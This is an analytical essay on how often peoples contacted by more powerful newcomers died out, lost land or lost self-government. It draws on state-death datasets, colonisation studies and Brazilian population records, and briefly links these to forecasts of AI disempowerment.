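# Dispossession and Loss of Self-Government after Contact with More Capable Newcomers

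## What can happen to a people after contact

Contact is the start of sustained dealings between a society and newcomers from outside its known world, together with the decades or centuries that follow. Spanish ships reached the Caribbean in 1492, Spanish soldiers reached central Mexico a generation later, and British settlers landed in Australia in 1788. In many such meetings the newcomers had, or later gained, a large advantage in weapons, organisation, technology or wealth, and the people already living there fared badly. Some peoples died out, and some lost most of their population and then grew again. Others lost few lives but most of their land, or kept the land but came under a foreign governor.

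There are two claims to test, and either could be false without the other. The first is that peoples most commonly survived contact but lost their land or self-government. The second is that biological extinction was rare. The first would be false if more peoples kept both their land and self-government, or if more died out, than survived with either loss. The first claim is easier to satisfy than it looks, because a people that kept all its land and lost only control of its foreign policy would count as support. So it helps to count each loss separately, and to define "loss" and "people" before counting.

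### Five losses

Deaths are the easiest loss to quantify, but the number misleads without a population and a period. A death fraction is the share of a stated population that an event kills within a stated time. The World's *European colonization of the Americas killed 10 percent of world population* (2019) gives an estimate of 56 million deaths in the Americas by the beginning of the 1600s. That is 90% of the Indigenous population before Columbus, and about 10% of the world's population at the time. As a share of world population, the toll is in the same range as that of the Black Death, which CuencaHighLife's *To understand pandemics, it is important to consider history’s worst-case scenarios* puts at 5% to 14%.

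How a people seems to have fared after contact also depends on when it is counted. Hamilton, Walker and Kesler (2014), in *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America*, studied census records of Indigenous groups in Brazil that had survived contact. Where the records covered the early years, numbers reached their lowest point 8.6 years after contact on average, and most groups were growing again by the end of the first decade. An observer in year eight might have expected such a people to vanish, even though it would be growing fast by year sixty.

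A population is biologically extinct when all its members have died and left no descendants. If even one family line survives, the population is not extinct in this sense. Not everyone who writes about extinction uses so strict a definition. In their computer simulations, Hamilton and colleagues treated a population as extinct once only one person remained. They also write that colonisation led to the extinction of about 75% of Brazil's known societies. Their figure is a share of societies, and some members of a lost society may have survived among its neighbours.

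Dispossession is the loss of ownership or use of land, by force, law, debt or sale under pressure. People can lose one without the other. A family may lose ownership of a field but go on ploughing it as tenants, and a people may keep good title to a forest that illegal loggers have already stripped. The risk of dispossession depends heavily on why the newcomers came. In a settler colony they come to live on the land, so they want it more than the inhabitants' labour. *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (Wolfe, 2006) calls this kind of colonialism "inherently eliminatory but not invariably genocidal". Wolfe argues that settlers try to dissolve the native society and build a new one on the land they have seized. They have sometimes done this through mass killing, but he argues that historians should distinguish elimination from genocide even where the two coincide.

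Self-government is a people's power to make and enforce its own rules and to conduct its own foreign relations. A people may lose control of its foreign relations long before it loses control of its courts. Under indirect rule, for example, a local prince stays in office and keeps his judges, but an outside power decides about war and treaties. Historians who count countries usually look at state death, which is the end of a state's independence regardless of what happens to its inhabitants. A conquest can also strip a people of power without greatly reducing its numbers. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a collection of historical analogies for AI risk, describes how the Normans won at Hastings in 1066 with a few thousand troops and then reorganised landholding, law and church offices until England's native elites had little power left, although the English went on living there.

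Cultural continuity is the passing of language, institutions and practices from one generation to the next, and cultural loss is a break in it. The loss becomes visible late: a language with 10,000 adult speakers and no child speakers looks healthy in a census, but will perhaps have no speakers left in sixty or seventy years.

Diplomats have had trouble with the same distinctions. An early draft of the United Nations declaration on the rights of Indigenous peoples used the phrase "ethnocide and cultural genocide" for taking a people's land, moving its population or absorbing it into another culture. The text that the United Nations (2007) adopted drops the phrase. One article protects life and physical integrity and forbids genocide, and the next deals with forced assimilation and the taking of land. Scholars of colonialism sometimes leave deaths off the list of harms. For example, *Conservative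 AI and social inequality* (2020), a paper about bias in software, names lost sovereignty, lost land and the deliberate destruction of cultures as the key injustices done to Indigenous peoples.

### One island, several histories

A people can suffer one kind of loss after contact without suffering the others. In an invented example, 10,000 people live on an island, where they farm, speak one language and obey a council of elders. A foreign ship calls once, brings a fever that kills 4,000 of them, and never returns. The survivors are in mourning, but they still have the island, the council and the language.

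Even if nobody falls ill, an island people can lose its land, its self-government or its language while keeping the other two. Suppose a trading company lends money against the harvest and owns most of the farmland within twenty years. The council still sits, and the children still speak their grandparents' language. Or suppose a governor abolishes the council and changes nothing else. Or suppose the governor leaves the council and the farms alone but sends every child to a school where the teachers punish anyone who speaks the island's language. After two generations, the islanders are as numerous as ever, own their farms and vote for their elders, but they can no longer understand their old songs.

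Extinction is the exception, because a people that has died out has also lost its land, council and language.

In practice, one kind of loss tends to lead to another. An epidemic empties fields that settlers then claim as waste land. Families whom settlers push onto poor soil eat worse and die younger. Hamilton and colleagues are fairly hopeful about Brazil's isolated groups, forecasting that they can recover from very small numbers if they survive the first losses and keep enough land to live on. An early death count will miss the deaths that follow from dispossession, and a land survey won't show that the owners had died before anyone took the land.

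### What counts as one case

To say which outcome is most common, we have to choose what counts as one case: a person, a people, a state, or a present-day country, and this choice can reverse the answer.

A hypothetical valley has 100,000 inhabitants. One large people of 91,000 farms the riverbank and has a king. Nine small peoples of 1,000 each live in the hills. Newcomers arrive, and in the first ten years disease and fighting kill a tenth of the river people (9,100) and 600 in each of the hill peoples (5,400 in all). The newcomers depose the king and annex his kingdom. The 400 survivors from each hill people move down to the river towns and marry there, and their grandchildren speak the river language and call themselves river people. Later, the whole valley becomes independent as one country.

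| Unit of count | Cases at the start | Cases lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons, by deaths in the first ten years | 100,000 | 14,500 | 14.5% |
| Peoples, by whether a distinct people remains | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Peoples, by whether any descendants remain | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| States, by whether the old state kept its independence | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Present-day countries, by independence today | 1 | 0 | 0% |

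All five rows are correct. Most individuals in the valley lived through contact, but most of its peoples did not last as distinct peoples, though none died out biologically. A historian of states would report that the conquerors defeated every one, while someone working from a modern map would find an independent country and record no loss.

The invented numbers describe one large people and many small ones, which is a common pattern. Small peoples are fragile because a bad season or a run of male births can wipe out a band of a dozen. In simulations by Hamilton and colleagues, the chance of dying out within a century of contact ranged from 98% for a group of two people to roughly zero for groups of more than 500. The groups most likely to die out therefore have great weight in a count of peoples but very little weight in a count of persons.

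Losses can be severe whether they are counted in societies or in people. For Brazil, the same paper estimates that about 75% of known societies and over 95% of the population were lost. That is strong evidence against the broad claim that extinction was rare. The narrower version of the claim holds only to the extent that the missing societies have living descendants, which a list of societies cannot show. Mergers make such a list even harder to interpret, because when two groups join after an epidemic, the list loses a name without any further deaths. Hamilton and colleagues suspect that some of the growth in their own records came from such mergers.

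*AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, raises an objection to the narrow definition of extinction. It observes that a hunter-gatherer band had little notion of a shared humanity, so the end of its way of life was, to its members, the end of the world, and the survival of other humans would have been little comfort. This is a fair objection to treating "not extinct" as "not so bad", but it is a poor reason to merge biological extinction with the end of a people as a people. Scattered descendants can sometimes relearn a language or win back land, which is impossible if there are no descendants. The two may also have differed in frequency, since biological extinction may have been rare even in places where the end of a people was common.

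### Why forecasters care

People who try to estimate the danger from advanced AI also draw on these cases. The past disasters they study killed limited shares of humanity. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* counts eleven events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's people within a decade. Some infer from such records that AI is unlikely to kill everyone. Others point to regional collapses after contact, as Terry does in a forum comment that lists the die-off of Native Americans among the precedents for catastrophe on the largest scale. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report a tournament in which specialists and skilled general forecasters debated such threats for four months, and neither side moved the other much. Both arguments from history measure outcomes by deaths, but the same cases can also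 be studied for how much the survivors could still decide. This bears on disempowerment, a lasting loss of humanity's power to decide its own future, with or without mass death. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list permanent disempowerment separately from extinction and the collapse of civilisation, since it could happen while people stayed alive and even prosperous. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) uses contact as an illustration, noting that many Indigenous artists in North America produce remarkable work today inside societies where their cultures have little relative influence.

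### Which newcomers

Most of the evidence comes from European expansion after 1492, first in the Americas and later across Africa, Asia, Australia and the Pacific. Other empires belong in the comparison wherever the data cover them, because a pattern that held only for Europeans might be due more to something particular to Europe, or to Eurasian diseases, than to gaps in power.

"More capable" means that one side could impose its will on the other. It does not imply that the stronger side had greater worth, fairer laws or better lives. Nor was the stronger side always wealthier. The Normans, for example, conquered societies richer and more populous than their own. Newcomers also had advantages that were not skills, such as resistance to smallpox in the Americas, where germs did much of the damage.

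The gap could also narrow quickly. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, a comparison by a self-described layperson with AI in mind, notes that Māori in New Zealand acquired firearms through trade and built sophisticated fortifications, and counts this among the reasons they kept more than Aboriginal Australians did. On that view, the difference in power should be measured at the time of the struggle, which may be decades after the first ship arrives.

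One bias comes from the definition, which includes newcomers who gained their advantage later and can often be identified only by how things turned out. Norse sailors who reached Newfoundland about a thousand years ago soon gave up and went home, and nobody lists them as more capable newcomers. If enough failures like that one are left out, the sample will contain more loss than contact in general produced. Its frequencies apply to peoples who met a stronger party and overstate the danger of meeting strangers in general.

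## Counts of states and countries that lost their independence

The loss of independence is better documented than the loss of land or language. Governments sign treaties, exchange envoys and issue proclamations when they annex a neighbour, so researchers can often date the end of a state to the year and sometimes to the day. But for a long time, the list political scientists used to count states left out most of those that Europeans took over.

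The list comes from the Correlates of War project, a collection of data on wars and states since 1816. According to WeSIS's *Country codes*, the guide to a database of social policy, a state before 1920 had to have more than 500,000 people, and diplomatic missions with both Britain and France at the rank of chargé d'affaires or above. A kingdom in Java or on the Niger with an army, a treasury and a long line of kings could still fail this test. Under these rules, the world had 23 states in 1820, all in Europe and the Americas. The political scientists Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths put the number for that year at about 219, according to *Before Colonization*, a review of their book in Asian Review of Books.

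### A longer list of states

The higher figure comes from the International System(s) Dataset, which lists states since 1816. *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2* (Butcher and Griffiths, 2020) counts a state if it has at least 10,000 people, autonomy over a specific population, and sovereignty that the relevant powers either acknowledge or do not contest. *Sovereign state* (Our World in Data, 2025) includes control of foreign relations in its summary of the conditions, so a state that comes under indirect rule is dropped from the list.

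The total depends a good deal on the minimum population a state needs to be counted. Griffiths and Butcher (2013), in *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816--2011*, set the minimum at 100,000. They counted 363 states over the whole period, and found that the number fell from 134 in 1816 to a low in 1912. When they lowered the minimum to 10,000 and searched harder, they added 120 states, removed one (Swat, in what is now Pakistan) and arrived at 482 between 1816 and 2016. The list is still growing, and the copy described in a software package manual, CRAN's *Many Data on State and State-Like Actors in the International System*, has 499 entries.

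A different definition of a state would change the numbers again. *A Precolonial Paradox* (Wilfahrt 2025) maps 248 states in nineteenth-century Africa alone. It counts a society as a state if it had a lasting ruling class, regular tribute or taxes, and an administration that could organise people in the outlying districts, for example to raise troops, whether or not outsiders recognised it. Totals from this kind of work are approximate, but no reasonable definition would bring the count back to 23.

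Whatever the exact number, most of these states were gone within a century. In *Before Colonization* (2025), Butcher and Griffiths conclude that the world had more states in 1825 than it has today. In *Colonization*, a short piece about the book, Griffiths writes that hundreds of states, mostly African and Asian, had almost entirely disappeared by about 1900. He suggests that this episode may have eliminated more states than any other in history. The old and new lists converge around the First World War because colonisers had by then removed nearly all the states on which the lists disagreed.

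The starting date makes the baseline slightly high. According to the Asian Review of Books, a count for South Asia that began earlier would first have risen steeply, because new states were forming in the eighteenth century on territory the shrinking Mughal Empire had lost. In northern Sumatra, pepper revenues helped the sultanates of Deli and Asahan break away from their overlord, Siak, early in the nineteenth century. Butcher and Griffiths date the end of both sultanates to the 1860s. The states that disappeared ranged in age from about a human lifetime to several centuries.

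### How the states ended

The number of states can fall for harmless reasons, such as two neighbours agreeing to merge, so Butcher and Griffiths code how each state ended. Their six codes are colonisation (takeover by an empire whose territory does not adjoin the state), conquest or annexation (any other foreign takeover), unification (a voluntary merger), dissolution (a break-up), partition (division by outside powers) and "other". They also record whether the state ended violently and whether the coder found the case ambiguous.

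Their codebook doesn't give totals for each code, but it lists the names and dates of the 120 states added in the second version, which allow a rough split. Seventeen are small German and Italian states, such as Lübeck and Lucca. They all ended between 1847 and 1866, twelve of them in 1866, when Prussia defeated Austria and reorganised northern Germany. The other 103 were in Africa, Asia, the Caucasus and the Pacific. Of these, 45 ended before 1880, 56 between 1880 and 1914, and two after 1914.

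European unification accounts for about one in seven of the endings in this sample. That figure is probably reliable only as an order of magnitude, because the sample contains only states that the first version had missed. Most of these are small, and the larger German and Italian kingdoms were already on the list. Not every German state joined willingly. Prussia conquered Frankfurt in 1866, occupying it with troops and then annexing it.

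Non-Europeans caused some of the remaining 103 state deaths. Siam crushed Vientiane in 1827, the Zulu broke the Ndwandwe kingdom around 1820, and an Afghan ruler took Herat in 1863. A few places are counted more than once. Gianyar, on the island of Bali, appears three times because it lost and regained its independence. Four Māori polities in New Zealand end on the same day in October 1835, when northern chiefs declared a common independence, and an entry for New Zealand then runs until the British annexation in February 1840. That makes five "state deaths", though the first four look more like a merger. Sarawak, in Borneo, had been ruled by an English family since 1841, so it was already under newcomers when it lost its independence to Britain in 1888.

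Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, argues that location also matters, because buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are especially likely to disappear. On this account, a state may die because of its location even if it is no weaker than states that survive. Her 2007 book, *State Death*, uses a corrected version of the Correlates of War list. *State Membership in the International System* describes how she searched British and French archives for treaties and added the polities that had signed them. The correction adds many rulers who dealt with Europeans by treaty without exchanging ambassadors, but it still can't include anyone with whom Europeans never signed a treaty.

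### Ninety-two countries out of 111

Economists have tended to count differently, starting with today's countries and asking what happened on their territory. *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization*, by Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein, covers 111 non-European countries with more than half a million people each, which together hold 95.4% of the population outside Europe. It counts a country as colonised if one or more of eight Western European powers took most of its territory between 1462 and 1945. By that test, 92 of the 111 were colonised.

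The two methods can describe the same place very differently. Ertan and colleagues treat Indonesia as one country that the Dutch colonised in 1755, because they date colonisation from the year when foreign rule covered a fifth of the territory. Butcher and Griffiths have eleven entries for the kingdoms of Bali alone, the last ending in 1911. The country count includes India and Hong Kong as one case each.

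Ertan and colleagues name 19 countries that escaped conquest, but they state that they count only conquest by Western Europeans. If the question is whether more capable newcomers took away a people's independence, conquest by Russia should count as much as conquest by Portugal. A recount that includes conquerors from outside Western Europe removes ten countries from the list.

| Whose rule counts | Colonised | Not colonised | Share colonised |
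|---|---|---|---|
| Western European powers only | 92 | 19 | 83% |
| Also Russia | 99 | 12 | 89% |
| Also Japan | 101 | 10 | 91% |
| Also American settlers | 102 | 9 | 92% |

Russia accounts for seven: Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan. Two of these are less clear. Russia took Armenia from Persia, so the Armenians were already under foreign rule. In Uzbekistan, the rulers of Bukhara and Khiva kept their thrones under Russian protection, although Ertan and colleagues count such indirect rule as colonisation elsewhere.

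Including Japan as a coloniser clearly adds Korea to the count. Taiwan is a less clear case because it was a Chinese province when Japan took it in 1895, so no independent state fell. Spain and the Netherlands had also held small settlements there in the 1600s. Ertan and colleagues treat Taiwan as uncolonised in their main analysis, but near the end of the paper they divide the sample into 93 colonised countries and 18 others. That is one more colonised country than in the main analysis, which is consistent with their alternative coding, where the Dutch colonised Taiwan in 1624.

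Liberia is the last of the ten. Black American settlers founded it in the 1820s, declared it independent in 1847 and then governed the peoples who already lived there. It is one of Africa's oldest independent republics, but for the peoples of the interior it was a settler colony.

The nine that remain are Afghanistan, China, Iran, Japan, Mongolia, Nepal, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, and most of them come with a qualification:

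- Mongolia spent more than two centuries under China's Qing dynasty.
- Ottoman sultans ruled Mecca and, at times, the eastern coast of what is now Saudi Arabia.
- Nepal lost a war to the East India Company in 1816 and had to accept a British resident.
- Britain and Russia divided Iran into spheres of influence in 1907.
- China gave up Hong Kong, and Japanese armies occupied much of its east after 1937.
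- Allied troops held Istanbul after the First World War.
- Japan signed treaties in the 1850s that limited its power to set its own tariffs.

Thailand and Afghanistan kept their rulers, but foreigners gained strong influence over them. Neither case resembles the annexation of Algeria, and it would be unreasonable to code both as losses. A definition broad enough to include such cases could easily push the share of losses to 100%, which is a reason to distrust it.

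Some corrections lower the share slightly. Cape Verde and Mauritius had no inhabitants when Europeans arrived, so no existing society lost its independence there. Without them the recount gives 100 of 109, still 92%. Ethiopia counts as colonised because Italy ruled it for five years from 1936, and coding it as free would lower the share by about one percentage point.

Counting people instead of countries makes a bigger difference. Ertan and colleagues report that just before the Second World War, colonies, dependencies and dominions covered two-fifths of the world's land but held only a third of its people. Another third of the land was former colonies that had already become independent. Europeans had therefore colonised most of the world's land at some point, but even at the height of empire most people did not live in a colony, partly because China, with its enormous population, never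 became one.

### What predicted escape

Ertan and colleagues suspected that societies which resembled Europe in 1500 were harder to conquer. They measured this resemblance by how long people in a territory had lived mainly from farming, how much of the period from 1 to 1500 they had spent under organised states, and which technologies they used in 1500, including writing, the plough, firearms and steel. They also included sailing distance from Brittany by the routes ships took before the Suez and Panama canals opened, overland distance, latitude, and how well the climate suited malaria.

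As expected, countries that Western Europeans never colonised had been farming longest, on average for about 7,000 years by 2000, compared with 4,100 years for those colonised from 1842 onwards and 3,100 for those colonised earlier. On the technology index, which runs from 0 to 1, the same groups average 0.64, 0.41 and 0.23 respectively.

To separate the influences, they fitted a logit model. It estimates the probability p that Europeans colonised a country from

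ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where each x is a fact about the country, such as its distance from Brittany, and each b is the weight that best fits the data. The quantity p / (1 − p) is the odds. In the model with all the variables, another 1,000 years of farming multiplies the odds of colonisation by about 0.70, and another 1,000 nautical miles of sailing multiplies them by about 0.71. A country at the sample's overall odds, nearly five to one, would fall to about 3.4 to one with an extra millennium of farming. Its probability of colonisation would drop from 83% to 77%. That is a real advantage, but hardly a shield.

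Land distance had eleven to sixteen times the weight of sea distance, which roughly matches how much more it cost to move goods by land than by sea before railways. Malaria delayed colonisation, especially in Africa, but did not make it significantly less likely.

Ertan and colleagues report a pseudo R² of 0.564 for the full model and interpret it as explaining well over half of the variation. In its usual form, this statistic is 1 minus the ratio of the model's log-likelihood to that of a model with no information about individual countries. Zero means that the model does no better than assigning every country the same 83% chance, and 1 means perfect prediction. The measures of early development (farming, statehood and technology) score 0.247 alone, and geography and disease score 0.509 alone. The two groups overlap heavily, so adding the early development measures to geography and disease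 raises the score by only 0.055. Many of the old civilisations that escaped were also far away, so these numbers don't establish that they escaped because they were advanced.

The result for early development is also fragile because it depends heavily on a few countries. When Ertan and colleagues drop five of their 111 countries (Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria), the score for early development alone nearly doubles, from 0.247 to 0.451. These five have some of the oldest farming in the world, but they came under Britain or France only around the end of the First World War, after centuries of Ottoman rule.

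The model's "escaped" group includes the seven countries that Russia ruled, as well as Korea, Taiwan and Liberia. Kazakhstan is far from Brittany but close to Russia, so distance may partly predict who did the conquering. Ertan and colleagues checked that their findings held without the seven former Soviet countries, but dropping those countries is not the same as counting them as losses. With only nine real escapes left, there would be very little data to fit a model to.

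### Protectorates

Afghanistan shows why coders disagree. Ertan and colleagues count indirect rule as colonisation but exclude places that their sources call a "sphere of influence", and they class Afghanistan as never colonised. According to *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich 2025), Afghanistan in the 1880s lay outside the British Empire, but Britain controlled its foreign relations and had promised to defend it. In 1885 Russian troops defeated an Afghan force near Panjdeh, on a poorly defined frontier, and Britain came close to war. Russian and British officials then settled the line, and Russia kept Panjdeh in exchange for other land that had not previously been in dispute.

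A government in that position controls its own courts but has little say in where its border runs. Neither "colonised" nor "not colonised" describes it well. Afghanistan should not count as sovereign in those years under the International System(s) Dataset's condition on foreign relations, but it escaped colonisation under the economists' rule. Both readings are sensible. Counting Afghanistan as a loss changes the recount above to 103 of 111.

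Judging independence by control of foreign relations has the opposite fault, because it can make a partial loss look total. Butcher and Griffiths date the end of Tonga's independence to 1900, when Britain took charge of its foreign affairs, but Tonga has kept its monarchy to this day. They date the end of Jaisalmer's independence to 1818, although the princes of this desert state in Rajasthan went on ruling under British supervision until India became independent. A total of state deaths counts cases like these the same as Benin, whose capital British troops sacked in 1897.

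Informal control sometimes led to firmer control. Goettlich mentions the Ottoman Empire and Siam as places where Europeans gained influence through trade and finance without annexing the country. In Egypt and Morocco, such influence turned into exclusive control by Britain and France respectively. A country's code can therefore depend on the year the researcher chooses, and some countries coded as a "sphere of influence" later came under firmer control.

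Afghanistan fits Fazal's point about buffer states poorly. It lay between two rival empires and survived, arguably because each preferred a buffer to a shared border. Goettlich's larger finding, that European states took no territory by force from one another's formal colonies between 1815 and 1914, helps explain why rivalry could have this effect. These states treated one another's borders as binding but the rights of non-Europeans as negotiable. Before annexation, an African or Asian ruler could sometimes play one empire against another, but afterwards he could not expect a rival European army to reverse the annexation.

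### Peoples without states, and states that came back

Registers of states leave out people who lived without a state. Wilfahrt calls an area "stateless" if it had no central ruler or only petty chiefs. Such areas made up much of Africa, most of Australia and large parts of the Americas. If their inhabitants lost all power over their own affairs, the International System(s) Dataset would not record it.

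Including stateless peoples would probably raise the rate of loss. The country count covers their land, and in that count, countries with a short history of statehood tended to be colonised earlier and more often. It is hard to be more exact because there is no agreed way to count stateless peoples. Counting each hunting band would give thousands of cases, far more than counting language groups.

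Many dead states, however, regained independence. The Asian Review of Books mentions Fiji, Korea and Cambodia. Among the countries that Ertan and colleagues count as colonised, foreign rule lasted 149 years on average, ranging from five in Ethiopia to 513 in Cape Verde. That average is longer than living memory but shorter than the history of most of these societies. Judging by today's map, conquest ended self-government for good far less often than the map of 1914 would suggest.

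Counting the countries that are independent today understates the loss in the settler colonies. Ertan and colleagues observe that the people who became independent were in many cases the descendants of the colonisers, "so that the process of colonization was never really reversed". The United States, Canada and Australia are sovereign, but the peoples who governed that land before contact did not regain it when those countries became independent. Present-day independence is good evidence of recovery in Cambodia but almost no evidence of it in Uruguay. In 11.5% of today's countries, according to ancestry data that Ertan and colleagues cite, less than a tenth of the population's ancestry goes back to people who lived there in 1500.

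Even where the old state did not return, parts of it often survived inside the new one. Griffiths notes that colonial regimes sometimes governed through institutions that nineteenth-century rulers had built. Such institutions could continue for decades under a foreign governor, so state death is a poor measure of whether a people lost its institutions.

### Contests that the newcomers lost

Both kinds of count record the final outcome and leave out earlier conflicts. Ethiopia destroyed an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, one of the heaviest defeats that Africans inflicted on a colonial power, but the country data list Ethiopia as "colonised, 1936". Omani forces drove the Portuguese out of Muscat, on the coast of Oman, in 1650, after the Portuguese had held it for well over a century. Ertan and colleagues mention this victory in a footnote, but their totals do not reflect it because Oman is not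 among their 111 countries. The totals also omit the defeat of the Dutch by the Chinese commander Zheng Chenggong, who expelled them from Taiwan in 1662.

The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues from cases like these, most fully in *Empires of the Weak* (2019), that Europeans in Asia and Africa were usually the weaker party on land for about two and a half centuries after 1500. They came in small numbers, traded from ports where local rulers tolerated them, paid tribute or showed deference when they had to, and relied on local soldiers, allies and credit. The great empires of the time were Asian, and their rulers had little reason to see a few coastal forts as a threat. In his view, historians who explain European expansion by better guns wrongly assume that the military advantage Europeans had in the nineteenth century already existed in the sixteenth.

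The country data support him on timing. Of the 92 colonised countries, 25 are in the Americas, and all of those were colonised before 1730. Elsewhere, Ertan and colleagues date only 13 colonisations to the 380 years before 1842, two of them on the uninhabited islands of Cape Verde and Mauritius, and 54 to the following 95 years. Four-fifths of the losses in Africa, Asia and the Pacific therefore came in the last fifth of the period. A count taken in 1750 would have suggested that countries almost everywhere outside the Americas could keep their independence after contact with Europeans.

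Historians who give more weight to military technology argue that it mattered in the early period too. Armed ships and artillery forts let tiny garrisons hold ports against much larger forces, even when the same Europeans could not have marched fifty miles inland. A broader reply is that Sharman's chronology is mostly right but not reassuring. Weakness at first contact did not last, and dependence on local rulers gave newcomers time to learn the country, raise troops and pick allies. In Bengal, a company that had traded with the ruler's permission ended up governing the province. Sharman does not dispute the outcome, and his endorsement of Butcher and Griffiths's book refers to the "mass extinction of non-Western polities occasioned by European imperialism".

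I think the reply is right about the final outcome, and Sharman is right about what a person could have known beforehand.

 

A better test would treat each attempt at conquest as a case, so that Adwa and Muscat counted alongside the later defeats. A society that faced repeated attempts could win most of its wars against newcomers and still lose its independence, because one defeat was enough. Neither the register of states nor the country data lists attempts, so neither can show how often a people who met a stronger party in a given decade kept their independence.

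## Population records: extinction, decline and recovery

India and Jamaica were both British colonies, so a count of colonised countries treats them alike. But nearly all the ancestors of today's Indians lived in India in 1500, while almost none of the ancestors of today's Jamaicans lived in Jamaica. Distinguishing a people that lost its government from one that nearly vanished requires population records, such as censuses, estimates of ancestry and DNA from old bones.

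### Where people's ancestors lived in 1500

Putterman and Weil (2008), in *Post-1500 Population Flows and the Long Run Determinants of Economic Growth*, estimated where the ancestors of each country's long-term residents lived in 1500. Their matrix has a row for each of 165 present-day countries and a column for each place of origin, and each entry is the share of that country's ancestry from that place. In the row for Malaysia, 60% of ancestry is from what is now Malaysia, 27% from China and 7.5% from India, with most of the rest from Indonesia and the Philippines.

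Someone with one Spanish and one Indigenous grandparent on each side counts as half Spanish and half Indigenous. Most sources classify people by ethnic group, which is a poor guide to such fractions, so Putterman and Weil used genetic studies for countries with large mixed populations. In Costa Rica, 86.5% of residents describe themselves as Spanish in origin, but the genetic estimate of the population's ancestry is 61% Spanish, 30% Indigenous and 9% African. In the first version of the matrix, Putterman and Weil assumed that the Indigenous people of Hispaniola, the island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic share, left essentially no descendants. DNA studies later estimated that 3.6% of Dominican ancestry is Indigenous.

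In the revised matrix, 16 of the 165 countries (9.7%) have less than 10% local ancestry, and 70% of countries have at least 90%. Ertan and colleagues quote 11.5% for the first group, which comes from the first version of the matrix, where 19 countries fell below 10%. In both versions, about 80% of the world's people live in countries with more than 90% local ancestry.

"Local" here includes ancestors from neighbouring countries. Otherwise Botswana would look like a case of mass replacement, because only 31% of its ancestry comes from within its borders. Another 67% comes from Africans who moved there from what is now South Africa in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. But this definition misses any people whose neighbours drove it out.

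Western Europeans colonised 92 of the 111 countries in Ertan and colleagues' sample, or 83%, so foreign rule was far more common than near-total replacement. The two percentages have different denominators because the matrix includes Europe, but even if all 16 low-ancestry countries belonged to the smaller sample, they would make up only 14% of it. Some of the 16 are not cases of loss to Europeans. Mauritius had no inhabitants to replace. In Taiwan, the settlers who outnumbered the original inhabitants were mainly Chinese, as the matrix's creators note in a VoxEU summary.

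Population replacement was uncommon if we count countries or people, but it happened across some of the largest territories on earth. Putterman and Weil estimate that about a third of the world's land, excluding Greenland and Antarctica, lies in countries where less than 20% of the population's ancestry is local.

A low share of local ancestry can come from immigration as well as deaths. To separate the two, Putterman and Weil compared the number of people alive in 1500 with the number of their descendants in 2000, again adding up fractions of ancestry.

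| Region | Population in 1500 (millions) | Local share of ancestry in 2000 | Descendants in 2000 per person alive in 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada | 1.12 | 3% | 9.1 |
| Mexico and Central America | 5.80 | 60% | 16.8 |
| Caribbean | 0.19 | 4% | 17.8 |
| South America | 7.65 | 23% | 10.5 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 0.20 | 3% | 3.7 |
| Europe | 77.7 | 98% | 16.0 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 38.3 | 98% | 19.5 |

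In every region of the Americas, the descendants of the people living there in 1500 now outnumber that population several times over. These descendants are a small share of the population in the north because the newcomers and their descendants multiplied much faster.

The last column's figure for the Americas is inflated, however, because it uses low estimates of the population in 1500, about 15 million for the two continents together. The estimate of 56 million deaths, 90% of the population, implies that about 62 million people lived there before Columbus. Using that number lowers the descendants per person from about 13 to about 3, compared with 16 for Europe. Regional averages also can't show whether a particular people died out, because the descendants of one large people can easily make up for the loss of a dozen small ones.

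### Crash and rebound in Brazil

The best evidence on small peoples comes from Brazil, where Hamilton and colleagues collected censuses of 238 surviving societies. The records are detailed for the last 40 to 50 years, and a few estimates go back more than a century. About a third of the series cover the population crash, while the others begin when the group was already small and growing.

Populations fell both before and after contact, which Hamilton and colleagues date from the start of sustained peaceful relations. Epidemics and violence often arrived earlier. In 22 groups with older estimates, made an average of 45 years before contact, the population had been 5.5 times as large as it was at contact. In 24 groups with censuses at contact and during the following 20 years, numbers fell by 43% on average after contact. A group of 1,000 that suffered both average losses would shrink to about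 180 by contact and to about 100 afterwards. This is only an illustration, because the averages come from different sets of groups, but it is consistent with the finding that three in four of the recorded crashes exceeded 80%.

About 85% of the surviving groups grew after contact, most of them by 3% to 4% a year, which is among the fastest growth on record for any human population. In the model that best fitted the early years, growth levels off at about 2.8% a year. At that rate, the group of 100 would need about 80 years to get back to 1,000, compared with just under 60 years at 4%.

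Besides mergers and migration, the age of the survivors helped populations recover. Epidemics kill mostly the very young and the old, which leaves an unusually high share of adults of childbearing age.

Two peoples can lose similar shares of their population at very different speeds. *The Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil*, a paper on the response to Covid-19, reports that the Munduruku lost 93% of their population between 1875 and 1956 and that the Nambikwara lost 90% between 1948 and 1956. On average, the Nambikwara lost about a quarter of their people each year, while the Munduruku lost about 3%, slowly enough for parents to raise children and teach them.

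Later contacts seem to have been less deadly. In *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*, Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015) compiled records of 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. These killed more than 11,000 people, with measles, influenza and malaria causing three-quarters of the deaths. Death rates fell over the decades and with time since a group's first peaceful contact. Hamilton and colleagues found no such trend in how fast groups grew after their populations crashed, so the improvement was probably in how many people survived epidemics rather than in how quickly populations recovered.

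All of these growth rates describe societies that survived. A society that died out in 1600 has no modern census, so it does not lower the average. Hamilton and colleagues cite as background a figure of about 75% for societies that became extinct, which their own data could not have produced. They apply it to Brazil in one place and to the Brazilian Amazon in another. If the 238 societies are the remaining quarter, about 700 others became extinct.

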